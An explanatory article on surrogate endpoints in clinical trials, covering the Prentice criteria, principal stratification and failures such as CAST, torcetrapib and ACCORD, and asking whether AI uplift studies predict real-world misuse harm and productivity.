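# Surrogate endpoints in medicine, and whether AI uplift measured in controlled studies predicts real-world harm and productivity

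## What a surrogate endpoint is, and what an uplift study measures

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that medical researchers use in place of the outcome they want to know about. Blood pressure is the usual example. A drug company can find out in a couple of months whether a pill lowers blood pressure, and doctors then expect the pill to prevent strokes over the following years. AI researchers now make a similar inference from uplift studies, which are experiments that measure how much better people do a task with help from an AI system. Governments and AI companies treat the results as evidence of whether, outside the experiment, AI will help someone build a weapon, for example, or make a software firm more productive. Medical researchers have studied this kind of inference since the late 1980s and have learned a good deal about when it fails.

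### Blood pressure and stroke

An endpoint is what researchers count or measure in a trial to judge a treatment. The true endpoint is the outcome that the decision about treatment is meant to affect. For a person with high blood pressure, that is a stroke, a heart attack or death. *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), by the statistician Ross Prentice, used the word "true" in this way and set strict formal conditions for calling a measure a surrogate. The treatment is what researchers give to one group and withhold from another. If they assign people to the groups at random and the groups are large, any sizeable difference at the end is probably due to the treatment.

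A trial needs far more people to detect a fall in strokes than a fall in blood pressure. Adler, Agodoa and colleagues (2021), in *Pharmacological blood pressure lowering for primary and secondary prevention of cardiovascular disease*, pooled 48 randomised trials with 344,716 participants. Over a median of about four years, 4.0% of participants had a stroke. Lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) by 5 mm Hg cut the risk of stroke by 13%, which would bring 4.0% down to about 3.5%. By the textbook formula, a trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference would need roughly 21,000 people in each group, followed for four years. Blood pressure readings in the pooled trials had a standard deviation of about 20 mm Hg, so a trial would need only about 250 people in each group to detect the 5 mm Hg fall itself.

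Researchers also use surrogates for ethical reasons. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016) points out that once good blood pressure drugs exist, it is unethical to leave patients on a placebo for years to count their strokes. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that between 20% and 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and how strictly the term is defined. Surrogates allow trials to be smaller and shorter, but such trials also give little information about a drug's harms.

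A surrogate stands in for a particular endpoint, and one that works for that endpoint may not work for another. In *Is blood pressure reduction a valid surrogate endpoint for stroke prevention?*, Lassere, Johnson and colleagues (2012) analysed 18 trials and found that a drug must lower systolic pressure by at least 7.1 mm Hg before one can confidently predict fewer strokes. They could find no such threshold for deaths. Blood pressure drugs do seem to prevent some deaths (Adler and colleagues found a 5% drop in cardiovascular deaths for each 5 mm Hg), but the link in those 18 trials was too weak to support a prediction for the next trial.

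### What a surrogate is not

Blood pressure has several uses in medicine besides standing in for stroke. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Glossary* (2016), part of a reference work known as BEST, distinguishes these uses. When a doctor diagnoses hypertension from several high readings, blood pressure is a diagnostic biomarker. In a healthy person, a high reading that warns of future disease is a risk biomarker. In someone who is already ill, it can be a prognostic biomarker, which indicates how likely a bad event is. If the reading falls after the patient starts a pill, it is a response biomarker, because it shows that the body has responded to the drug.

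A surrogate endpoint is a response biomarker for which a treatment's effect on the measurement should predict its effect on how the patient "feels, functions, or survives". Biomarkers used for diagnosis or risk reflect differences between people, and those differences can be real even if changing the biomarker doesn't predict a change in the patient's health. For example, stained fingers are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both, but cleaning the fingers doesn't prevent cancer.

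Epidemiologists call a measurement of this kind a correlate. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) quotes a well-known line by Fleming and DeMets, "a correlate does not a surrogate make", and draws the causal paths behind it. In the ideal case, the treatment affects survival only by changing the surrogate. In practice, a treatment may also help or harm survival directly, and the surrogate won't measure that effect. Or the treatment may affect the surrogate and survival by separate routes, while a background factor, such as how ill the patient was to begin with, makes the two look connected.

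BEST has one more category that matters for AI, the intermediate clinical endpoint. Exercise tolerance in heart failure is an example. Researchers can measure it early and may use it to predict survival, but unlike a blood test result, it also matters to patients in itself, because they want to be able to climb the stairs.

### Uplift studies

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, 2026) define a human uplift study as one that measures how much having access to or using an AI system affects people's performance on a task, relative to a control group. The treatment group (or "arm") gets access to the AI, while the control group does not but can usually still use ordinary internet search. Of the 16 studies whose researchers they interviewed, 15 were randomised trials with at least two arms.

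The word "uplift" has been used in different ways. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND applies it to any increase in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, without measuring human performance. RAND's definition is the most useful here because it covers programmers as well as attackers, but it should also allow for negative uplift, since some people do worse with AI.

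A trial by the research group Active Site shows what the usual results look like. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%), a difference of minus 1.4 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's rate divided by the internet group's, is 0.79. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that the data do not rule out, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With only nine successes in total, the results are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half.

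Ratios and differences can give very different impressions. A risk ratio of 2 describes a rise from one success in a thousand to two, but also from 400 to 800. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) prefer the ratio, performance with AI divided by performance without it, because researchers can compare it across tasks with different scoring. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, which they propose to treat as a flag for a new and dangerous capability. That seems risky in small studies. Their own review of the public evidence includes experiments with eight or ten people per condition, where one success with AI and none without it could easily be luck.

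The choice of control group matters as much as the choice of AI. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a measured effect is "always relative to something". Uplift studies also have no placebo, because people know whether they are talking to a chatbot, and their expectations may change how they work.

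### Two ladders of outcomes

A researcher could measure several things between an AI model and a victim. It helps to order them as rungs on a ladder.

| Rung | In biology | In computer crime |
|---|---|---|
| Model score on a benchmark | A model answers a fixed set of virology questions | A model solves a fixed set of hacking puzzles |
| A person's written answer | A novice with AI writes out a laboratory procedure | A novice with AI writes out a plan of attack |
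| A physical or operational task completed | The novice grows living cells in a wet lab, where people handle real biological material | The novice breaks into a practice network |
| An attempt in the world | Someone tries to make and release a pathogen | Someone attacks a real company |
| Harm | People fall ill or die | People lose money, data or services |

The trial by Hong and colleagues is on the third rung. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) is on the second, because its novices answered biology questions and wrote code, with or without AI, but did no lab work.

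For paid work, software in particular, the ladder has four rungs, from lowest to highest: the time a task takes, the amount of code programmers produce, the products firms release, and the value users get from them. The lower rungs resemble exercise tolerance, since an hour saved is worth something to the person who saves it, whatever happens to the product. On the misuse ladder, by contrast, a completed laboratory exercise hurts nobody and matters to a security official only for what it predicts.

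Each rung can serve as a surrogate for the one above it, and researchers already use them this way. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest fitting a regression that predicts uplift from a model's benchmark scores, so that a developer can estimate a new version's uplift without recruiting people each time. They call the prediction a surrogate, and would keep human trials for spot checks and for forecasts above a danger threshold. Because experimenters can't ethically ask volunteers to carry out a real attack, they propose using safe proxy tasks, and trusting a proxy once uplift on it predicts uplift on similar tasks well enough. But their worked protocol sets a low bar, accepting a correlation of 0.25, at which the proxy accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the target.

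Each additional link between a benchmark and real-world harm also tends to weaken the prediction. In the simplest model, the effect on each outcome depends only on the effect on the one before it, so the correlations between effects multiply. With four links of 0.8 each, the correlation between the effect on the benchmark and the effect on harm is about 0.41.

### The question, and two others that resemble it

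Let τ<sub>S</sub> be the effect of AI access on the task that researchers measured, and τ<sub>Y</sub> its effect on the true endpoint, such as attacks that cause harm or useful software delivered. An uplift study estimates τ<sub>S</sub>, but a government or company wants to know τ<sub>Y</sub>. They need to know how likely a real increase in harm or value is, given the measured uplift, and how large it would be.

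The notation comes from *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), which applies the medical theory to a commercial problem. A firm changes its AI product, scores the new version offline, and wants to know whether it can release the change without a live experiment on users. For a customer support chatbot, the offline score might be the share of sample replies that a grader judges to have resolved the customer's problem, while the true endpoint is the share of customers who do not have to come back within seven days. Firms usually check that the grader agrees with human judges, or that the test ranks different models as people would. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, argues that neither check is relevant to the release decision, which depends on whether past changes that raised the offline score also raised the live outcome. Across 183 past interventions from the Upworthy Research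 Archive, that relationship was weak even though the offline score and the live outcome had both been measured precisely, and the decision rule required a live test for every intervention.

Social scientists study two related problems, construct validity and external validity, that are easy to confuse with this one. Construct validity concerns whether a task measures what it is meant to measure. If a study of coding skill uses a score that rewards long answers, AI can raise the score without raising the skill. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes a well-run experiment on a badly chosen measure as "a credible answer to the wrong question". External validity concerns whether the effect also holds for other people and settings, such as when the participants are experts instead of students or use next year's model.

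A measure can be accurate, and an effect on it can hold across settings, without the measure being a valid surrogate. For example, a cuff may read blood pressure correctly, and a drug may lower it in every hospital that tries it, but that doesn't establish that patients will have fewer strokes. Similarly, keeping a line of human cells alive through three rounds of transfer may be a fair test of laboratory skill, and AI may help novices pass it in any country. The number of biological attacks could still stay the same if something other than skill at growing cells holds attackers back. It could also rise even if the study found no uplift. Researchers have to pick one route to a weapon in order to study anything, as another expert told Paskov and colleagues, and a null result on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

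Some definitions of external validity are broad enough to include surrogacy. Paskov and colleagues, for example, include generalising to different outcomes as well as to different people and contexts. Surrogacy is still worth treating separately because it requires a different kind of evidence. Researchers can test whether an effect holds elsewhere by repeating the same task with new people, but this can't connect the task to an outcome that nobody recorded. Making that connection requires a set of comparisons in which researchers measured both. Dozens of trials have measured both blood pressure and strokes, but no one is going to run a trial that randomly assigns AI access and counts biological attacks.

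## The Prentice criteria

When a trial has recorded both a surrogate and the true endpoint, researchers can use the data to check the surrogate, but they first need a criterion for whether it passes. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, Prentice proposed a stricter criterion than a strong correlation between the two, though some of his colleagues were content with something like that. Statisticians have been extending or disputing his criterion ever since.

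### The definition and the four conditions

Prentice defined a surrogate as a measure for which a test of the null hypothesis, the assumption that a treatment makes no difference, is also a valid test of the null hypothesis for the true endpoint. A treatment must therefore change both the surrogate and the true endpoint, or neither. The definition doesn't cover the size of the change. Prentice considered including that too, but settled for a yes-or-no link because researchers could apply it much more readily.

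A measure can meet the definition for one kind of treatment and fail it for another. Prentice gives the example of smoking history, which may be a reasonable surrogate when comparing education programmes for preventing lung cancer, but would be no use when comparing drugs meant to prevent the cancer chemically.

A single trial can't verify the definition, because it gives only one result for the surrogate and one for the true endpoint. Prentice therefore derived conditions that researchers can check with individual patient data. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) lists them as four criteria, where Z stands for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true endpoint (Schultzberg's Y).

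1. Z affects S.
2. Z affects T.
3. S is associated with T.
4. T is independent of Z given S. Among patients with the same value of S, the treated and the untreated have the same risk. In symbols, P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Prentice's own criteria were conditions 3 and 4, stated for rates of death or disease over time, plus a restriction that matters when S has more than two values.

Suppose that S is either good or bad, that 10% of patients with a good S die, and that 30% of patients with a bad S die, whichever treatment they had. The treatment raises the share of patients with a good S from 20% to 60%. With 1,000 patients in each group, the trial would look like this:

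| | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with good S | 600 | 200 |
| Deaths among them | 60 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Patients with bad S | 400 | 800 |
| Deaths among them | 120 (30%) | 240 (30%) |
| All deaths | 180 (18%) | 260 (26%) |

All four conditions hold. The treatment gives an extra 40% of patients a good S, and patients with a good S have a risk 20 percentage points lower. Since 40% of 20 points is 8 points, this matches the whole difference between 26% and 18%.

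### Why the fourth condition does most of the work

The death rate in either group is an average of the death rates at each level of S, weighted by the share of patients at that level:

P(T | Z) = Σ<sub>s</sub> P(T | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z)

A treatment could change this average by changing the risks (the first factor) or the shares (the second). The fourth condition holds the risks fixed, so if the treatment doesn't change the shares either, the two groups must have the same death rate. *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) proves this in three lines for outcomes that either happen or don't.

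The other three conditions are much easier to meet. Suppose the treatment in the table also has a side effect that adds 4 points to every treated patient's risk. Then 14% of treated patients with a good S die and 34% of those with a bad S, or 22% overall. The treatment still improves S and saves lives, and S still predicts death, so the first three conditions hold. But anyone who looked only at S would expect a benefit of 8 points, twice the real one. If the side effect added more than 8 points, the treatment would kill more people than it saved, even though S improved just as much.

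Prentice worked through several real candidate surrogates and found the fourth condition hard to satisfy. Doctors often judge a cancer drug by whether the tumour disappears. For tumour disappearance to be a surrogate for death, the drugs in the trial must not differ in any effect on survival that doesn't involve the tumour, such as life-threatening toxicity. Patients whose tumours remain must also have the same risk of death on either drug, which is doubtful if one drug more often shrinks tumours without eliminating them.

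In studies of breast cancer screening, researchers would like to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out carry almost no risk of death, but narrow enough that once a woman has such a diagnosis, her prospects don't depend on whether she had been screened. Prentice thought that biological knowledge might suggest a definition that meets both requirements, and that a study with data on advanced cancers and deaths could then test it.

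Prentice ended the paper "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates, partly because of the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial. The intervention group ended up with lower blood pressure and cholesterol and smoked less than the controls, but the expected difference in deaths from heart disease didn't appear. The benefit of lowering a risk factor may take years to appear, and may never make up for the earlier damage. For example, someone who quit smoking last year still has a higher risk than someone who never smoked.

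In an uplift study, the fourth condition would mean that people who did equally well on the task were equally likely to cause harm afterwards, whether or not they had AI for the task.

### When S has more than two values

If S can only be good or bad, and the fourth condition holds, the treatment's effect on T equals the difference in risk between a bad S and a good S, multiplied by the difference between the groups in the share of patients with a good S. The third condition guarantees that the first difference isn't zero, so the treatment affects T exactly when it affects S. Buyse and Molenberghs conclude that for a two-valued surrogate the conditions are equivalent to Prentice's definition.

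When S has three values, the equivalence no longer holds, as Buyse and Molenberghs show with invented data on 1,000 patients. In both groups, the risk of the bad outcome is 20%, 50% or 80%, depending on the level of S. The control group has 50 patients at the lowest-risk level, 300 at the middle level and 150 at the highest, while the treatment group has 150, 100 and 250. The treatment changes S a great deal by moving patients out of the middle level in both directions, yet 280 of the 500 patients in each group have the bad outcome.

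In *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, Berger (2004) made this gap into a general objection. The fourth condition guarantees that if a treatment affects T, it also affects S. It does not guarantee the converse, that an effect on S means an effect on T, though many people believed it did. A drug company that has shown that a pill lowers blood pressure needs the converse to conclude that the pill prevents strokes. The guaranteed direction is more useful to a government worried about misuse of AI, because if the condition held, a true absence of uplift on the task would rule out an increase in harm.

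Prentice had seen the gap and added the extra restriction to close it. The restriction excludes treatments that change S but whose effects on average risk cancel out exactly. Prentice thought it would usually be harmless, but said that researchers would have to justify it from what they know about how risk depends on S. This is easy for a drug that lowers everyone's blood pressure a little, when risk rises steadily with pressure. It is much harder for a treatment that helps some people and harms others, and Berger's objection is serious in that case.

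### The proportion explained

The fourth condition is all or nothing, and few real surrogates could carry the whole of a treatment's effect. Freedman and colleagues proposed measuring how much of it they do carry. The proportion explained is

1 − (effect of treatment after adjusting for S) / (total effect of treatment)

If the treatment in the first example also cut the risk by 2 points at each level of S, by some route that S doesn't reflect, treated patients would have a risk of 8% if S is good and 28% if it is bad, and 16% of them would die. The total effect would be 10 points and the effect among patients with the same S would be 2 points, so the proportion explained would be 1 − 2/10, or 80%.

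Freedman and colleagues tried the measure on a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men who took the drug or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. After the first year, 8.8% of the men on placebo had a heart attack or died of heart disease, against 6.9% of those on the drug. The drug's effect was 0.261 in a logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, which measures effects in logarithms of odds. The effect fell to 0.131 when they compared men with similar cholesterol levels one year into the trial. Cholesterol therefore explained about half of the benefit, but the 95% confidence interval for that share ran from 7% to 591%.

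The interval is so wide because the measure is a ratio whose denominator, the total effect, was only just over twice its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). Values close to zero were hard to exclude, and when a denominator is close to zero, small changes in it change the ratio greatly. Freedman and colleagues calculated that the total effect should be at least four times its standard error. For a drug as effective as cholestyramine, that would take roughly 13,000 men. Even then, if the surrogate truly explained the whole effect, the trial would have a 92% chance of showing that it explained more than half, but only a 25% chance of showing that it explained more than three quarters.

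A trial that large would also defeat much of the purpose of a surrogate. As Buyse and Molenberghs point out, researchers who already know a treatment's effect on the true endpoint so precisely hardly need one. Prentice's partial answer is that one large trial might establish a surrogate for a family of related treatments, so that later ones wouldn't need a trial of that size. That works only if the new treatments act in the same way as the old, and Buyse and Molenberghs warn that even a formally validated surrogate may mislead when they don't.

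The proportion explained isn't really a proportion, either, because it can exceed 100% or be negative. If the treatment in the example added 2 points of risk at each level of S instead of removing them, the total benefit would be 6 points and the adjusted effect a harm of 2 points, so S would "explain" 133% of the benefit. A treatment that made S worse but helped by another route would give a negative figure. The figure also depends on the scale used for the treatment effect. Freedman and colleagues describe a case in which the same results give 50% when the effect is a logarithm of odds and 73% when it is an excess in odds, and they admit that the choice is often somewhat arbitrary.

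### Passing because the trial was small

To test the fourth condition, researchers usually check whether the treatment still has a statistically significant effect on T after they adjust for S. If it does, the surrogate fails. If it doesn't, the surrogate may be good, or the trial may have been too small to detect the remaining effect. A non-significant result can't prove that the remaining effect is zero.

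Buyse and Molenberghs analysed a trial that illustrates the problem. It gave 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight, either interferon or a placebo. The true endpoint was losing at least three lines on an eye chart after a year, and the candidate surrogate was losing at least two lines after six months. Interferon was harmful, as 54% of the patients who took it lost at least three lines in a year, compared with 38% on placebo. The surrogate easily met the first three conditions. After adjustment for the surrogate, the effect of interferon was no longer significant (P = 0.34), so on the usual reading the fourth condition held too.

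Among patients who had not lost two lines by six months, however, 9 of the 40 on interferon (22.5%) lost three lines by the end of the year, against 9 of the 65 on placebo (14%). The difference could be chance or harm that the six-month reading missed, and 18 patients are too few to tell. The proportion of the treatment effect explained by the surrogate was 45%, with an interval from −30% to 435%. With ten times as many patients and the same pattern, the interval would have run from 22% to 75%, and the researchers would probably have concluded that the surrogate missed at least a quarter of the effect.

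Researchers still treat non-significant results as proof that the fourth criterion is met. *Potential surrogate endpoints for overall survival in locoregionally advanced nasopharyngeal carcinoma*, an analysis of a randomised cancer trial, tested whether treatment affected five-year survival among patients whose disease had returned early and among those whose disease had not. Every P value was above 0.10, and the paper reported that the criterion was satisfied.

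Measurement error, by contrast, can make a good surrogate look bad. A man's cholesterol varies between readings, and a reading after one year is only a rough guide to his level over seven. Adjusting for that reading removes only part of the treatment effect that acts through his actual cholesterol level. Freedman and colleagues note that some effect would have remained after adjustment in the cholestyramine trial even if cholesterol were a perfect surrogate.

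The criteria can still weed out poor surrogates. If a treatment still has a large effect on the true endpoint after adjustment for S, that is good evidence that the treatment works through another pathway or that S measures the right pathway poorly. The criteria are less favoured as a way to approve good surrogates. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for planning trials, calls them "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". Molenberghs, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, add that requiring significant effects wastes evidence, since a trial in which a treatment changed neither endpoint may be consistent with a good surrogate. They consider it more promising to compare effects across many trials.

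### Nobody assigns S at random

More data would narrow the intervals, but it would not make treated and untreated patients with the same S alike. Randomisation makes the treatment and control groups alike only at the start, and S comes after the treatment, which may have changed which patients end up at each level of S. Wolfson and Henn (2014) explain in *Hard, harder, hardest* that S and T may share causes, such as a patient's general frailty, that distort any comparison between patients with the same S.

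Three imaginary drugs show how far this can go. For each drug, 20% of patients would have a good S with or without it, 40% would have a good S only with it, and 40% would have a bad S either way. The table gives each group's risk of death without the drug, then with it.

| Type of patient | Share | Drug A | Drug B | Drug C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S good either way | 20% | 10% → 10% | 10% → 10% | 4% → 4% |
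| S good only with the drug | 40% | 30% → 10% | 20% → 10% | 20% → 10% |
| S bad either way | 40% | 30% → 30% | 40% → 30% | 40% → 40% |
| All patients | 100% | 26% → 18% | 26% → 18% | 24.8% → 20.8% |

Drug A, the treatment from the first example, saves lives only among patients whose S it improves. A trial of drug B would produce the same data. In both groups of the trial, 10% of patients with a good S would die, as would 30% of those with a bad S. Drug B therefore passes the fourth condition, even though half of its 8-point benefit goes to patients whose S it doesn't change.

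Drug C has the opposite problem. It saves lives only by improving S, but it fails the fourth condition badly. Among patients with a good S, 8% of those on the drug die, compared with 4% of the controls. Among patients with a bad S, the figures are 40% and 30%. The drug looks harmful at both levels because the controls with a good S are all naturally robust, while the treated patients with a good S include frailer people whom the drug has helped. The treated patients who still have a bad S are the frailest of all. The proportion explained would be between 200% and 350%.

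*On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) proves that the fourth condition holds in a randomised trial if the treatment has no direct effect on T and if S and T have no unmeasured common cause. Researchers can therefore try to measure the common causes before treatment begins and compare patients who match on those as well as on S. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) uses this version of the condition, in which T is independent of treatment given both S and the patient's characteristics before treatment. This approach depends on knowing which characteristics matter. Wolfson and Henn are doubtful, because scientists often understand a new biomarker too poorly to say what else affects it.

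### Principal stratification

In 2002 the statisticians Frangakis and Rubin proposed a different basis for judging surrogates. Every patient has two potential values of S, one with the treatment and one without it. Patients with the same pair of values form a principal stratum, and the first three rows of the table above are principal strata. A patient's stratum, like their age and sex, is the same whichever treatment they get. Randomisation therefore balances the strata between the treated and untreated groups, so comparing deaths within a stratum gives a causal effect that isn't distorted by frailty or anything else.

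On this view, a good surrogate must satisfy causal necessity, which Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, describe as the rule that a treatment can affect T only if it has also affected S. Drugs A and C satisfy the rule, and drug B breaks it because it saves people whose S would have been bad either way. These are the results we would want, and they differ from those of the Prentice criteria for both B and C. Gilbert and Hudgens developed the idea further in *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints* and, according to Wolfson and Henn, also required that a large enough effect on S always come with some effect on T.

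Nobody can see which stratum a patient is in, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. Researchers observe one value of S and have to guess the other. Drugs A and B give identical trial data, so no analysis of the data could tell them apart, however large the trial.

To get any further, researchers have to make assumptions, and Wolfson and Henn explain when these are plausible. One common assumption is that S has the same value in everyone who goes untreated. This holds if S is the blood level of a substance that the body makes only from the drug, because the level is zero in every patient on placebo. Researchers then know every patient's untreated value, but they still have to guess what S would have been on the drug for the controls. Another common assumption is that the treatment doesn't make S worse in anyone. A trial can't confirm this, because it can show only that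 S did not get worse on average. The table relies on this assumption, so it has no row for patients whose S is good only without the drug.

Statisticians disagree about whether the method is worth these assumptions. In a discussion printed in *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Devan Mehrotra defended using it as the main analysis of a major HIV vaccine trial, to test whether the vaccine lowered the amount of virus in people who would have caught HIV whether or not they were vaccinated. Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that "you have no idea who those individuals are", in the trial or in the next population. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* makes a similar objection and adds that the group may be very small or may not exist, and that no real experiment could disprove the assumptions.

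Principal stratification is most useful for stating precisely what we want to know about a surrogate. It explains why two drugs with the same trial results can deserve different verdicts, but we can't use it to tell which drug we have. It also doesn't rule out surrogates that mislead about the direction of a treatment's effect. According to *Principal causal effect identification and surrogate endpoint evaluation by multiple trials* (2015), a treatment can make the true endpoint worse even when it improves a surrogate that meets either Prentice's criterion or the principal-stratification one, and when that surrogate improves the true endpoint on average.

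## Surrogates that failed in medicine, and why

Most of the surrogates that misled doctors predicted illness well and had a plausible biological explanation. Researchers discovered the failures by running large randomised trials that counted deaths or fractures as well as the surrogate.

### Two treatments that improved the surrogate and killed patients

After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the beats, and it seemed natural to expect the drugs to prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with encainide, flecainide and moricizine in patients who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. The planners seem to have expected the drugs to help.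 According to DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, a set of lecture slides, the monitoring plan had a formal boundary for benefit but only an advisory one for harm.

Before assigning patients to groups, the CAST researchers tried the drugs on each patient and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. Of the 2,309 patients recruited by March 1989, 1,727 (75%) had their extra beats suppressed and were randomly assigned the drug or a placebo. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) found that after an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The relative risk was 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5), and the investigators stopped both drugs.

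In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (NEJM Journal Watch, 1991). Arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Fainting, non-fatal arrhythmias and heart failure were about equally common in both groups, so a smaller trial that looked only at side effects would probably have missed the danger. The investigators could not explain how the drugs killed people.

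The surrogate is particularly hard to defend against CAST, because the drugs had already improved it in every patient who entered the comparison. Most of these patients belonged to the principal stratum whose surrogate would be good with the drug and bad without it. They should have benefited most if the surrogate were valid, but their death rate more than doubled. However, *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, argues that doctors have wrongly extended the result from heart attack survivors to people with quite different heart conditions.

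Torcetrapib had a similar history. People with more HDL, or "good", cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. Torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol out of HDL particles, and it also lowers LDL, the harmful kind. In the ILLUMINATE trial, 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease received either atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin plus torcetrapib. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25% in the torcetrapib group.

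The researchers had planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years but stopped after a median of 550 days. The American College of Cardiology's *Investigation of Lipid Level Management to Understand its Impact in Atherosclerotic Events* (2010) reports that 6.2% of the torcetrapib group had a heart attack, a stroke or another major cardiovascular event, compared with 5.0% of the controls. In the torcetrapib group, 1.2% died, compared with 0.8% of the controls, a 58% higher death rate (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%).

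Torcetrapib also raised systolic blood pressure by 5.4 mm Hg, against 0.9 in the control group, but this can't explain much of the harm. In the pooled trials of Adler and colleagues, 5 mm Hg made a difference of about 5% to cardiovascular deaths, whereas ILLUMINATE had 40% more such deaths with torcetrapib than without it (49 against 35). It also had twice as many deaths from other causes (40 against 20). Patients whose pressure rose by more than 2.5 mm Hg died less often than the rest (0.9% against 1.5%), but this is weak evidence because nobody assigned the pressure rises at random. Another possible cause is that torcetrapib increased aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The investigators also couldn't rule out that blocking CETP was harmful in itself.

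HDL may never have been protective. *Obicetrapib Impact on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (2025), a poster from the company developing a newer CETP blocker, cites genetic studies and reanalyses of trials in which people with low CETP activity were protected by lower LDL rather than higher HDL. That would explain why raising HDL did no good. It makes the harm harder to explain, though, because torcetrapib also lowered LDL, which should have prevented some heart attacks, so the drug's harmful effects must have been large enough to outweigh that benefit.

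### The same reading, reached in different ways

Doctors monitor diabetes with HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin that has sugar attached, which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Among people with diabetes, those with a higher HbA1c have more heart disease. The ACCORD trial tested whether lowering HbA1c to near-normal levels would prevent heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. It enrolled 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes, about a third of whom had already had a cardiovascular event. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c below 6% in the intensive group and between 7.0% and 7.9% in the standard group.

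They reached 6.4% and 7.5%, so the treatment clearly worked on the surrogate. *Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* reports that the glucose part of the trial stopped after 3.6 of its planned 5.6 years, when 257 patients in the intensive group had died and 203 in the standard group. Two other trials tested intensive treatment at about the same time, and *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* puts the results side by side:

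| | ACCORD | ADVANCE | VADT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,251 | 11,140 | 1,791 |
| Final HbA1c, intensive and standard | 6.4% and 7.5% | 6.4% and 7.0% | 6.9% and 8.4% |
| Deaths in the intensive group | 22% more | 7% fewer (not significant) | 6.5% more (not significant) |
| Severe low blood sugar, intensive and standard | 16.2% and 5.1% | 2.7% and 1.0% | 21.1% and 9.9% |

The intensive groups in ACCORD and ADVANCE ended at the same HbA1c, but only ACCORD had a clear excess of deaths. The way ACCORD's doctors lowered HbA1c, or something about the patients, must have mattered. ACCORD's intensive group took more drugs and had far more episodes of dangerously low blood sugar than ADVANCE's. But these episodes were even more common in VADT, where deaths rose only slightly, although VADT was too small to be conclusive.

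Some researchers doubt that intensive treatment caused any deaths. *Protective effect of intensive glucose lowering therapy on all-cause mortality* reanalysed ACCORD, adjusting for patients whose treatment was switched during the trial, and concluded that intensive treatment lowered mortality. That adjustment relies on assumptions that a plain comparison of the randomised groups doesn't need, so the original count of 257 deaths with intensive treatment and 203 with standard treatment is still the better guide to what happens when doctors adopt intensive treatment.

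HbA1c does better as a surrogate for other outcomes. All three trials reduced damage to small blood vessels, which causes blindness and kidney failure in people with diabetes, according to *Association between On-Treatment Haemoglobin A1c and All-Cause Mortality*. Long-term follow-up of an earlier British trial in newly diagnosed patients also found fewer heart attacks and strokes. The choice of drug also matters. According to Hsiao, Tian and Parast's *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025), American regulators approved Jardiance for diabetes because it lowered blood sugar, and a trial two years later showed that it reduced cardiovascular deaths.

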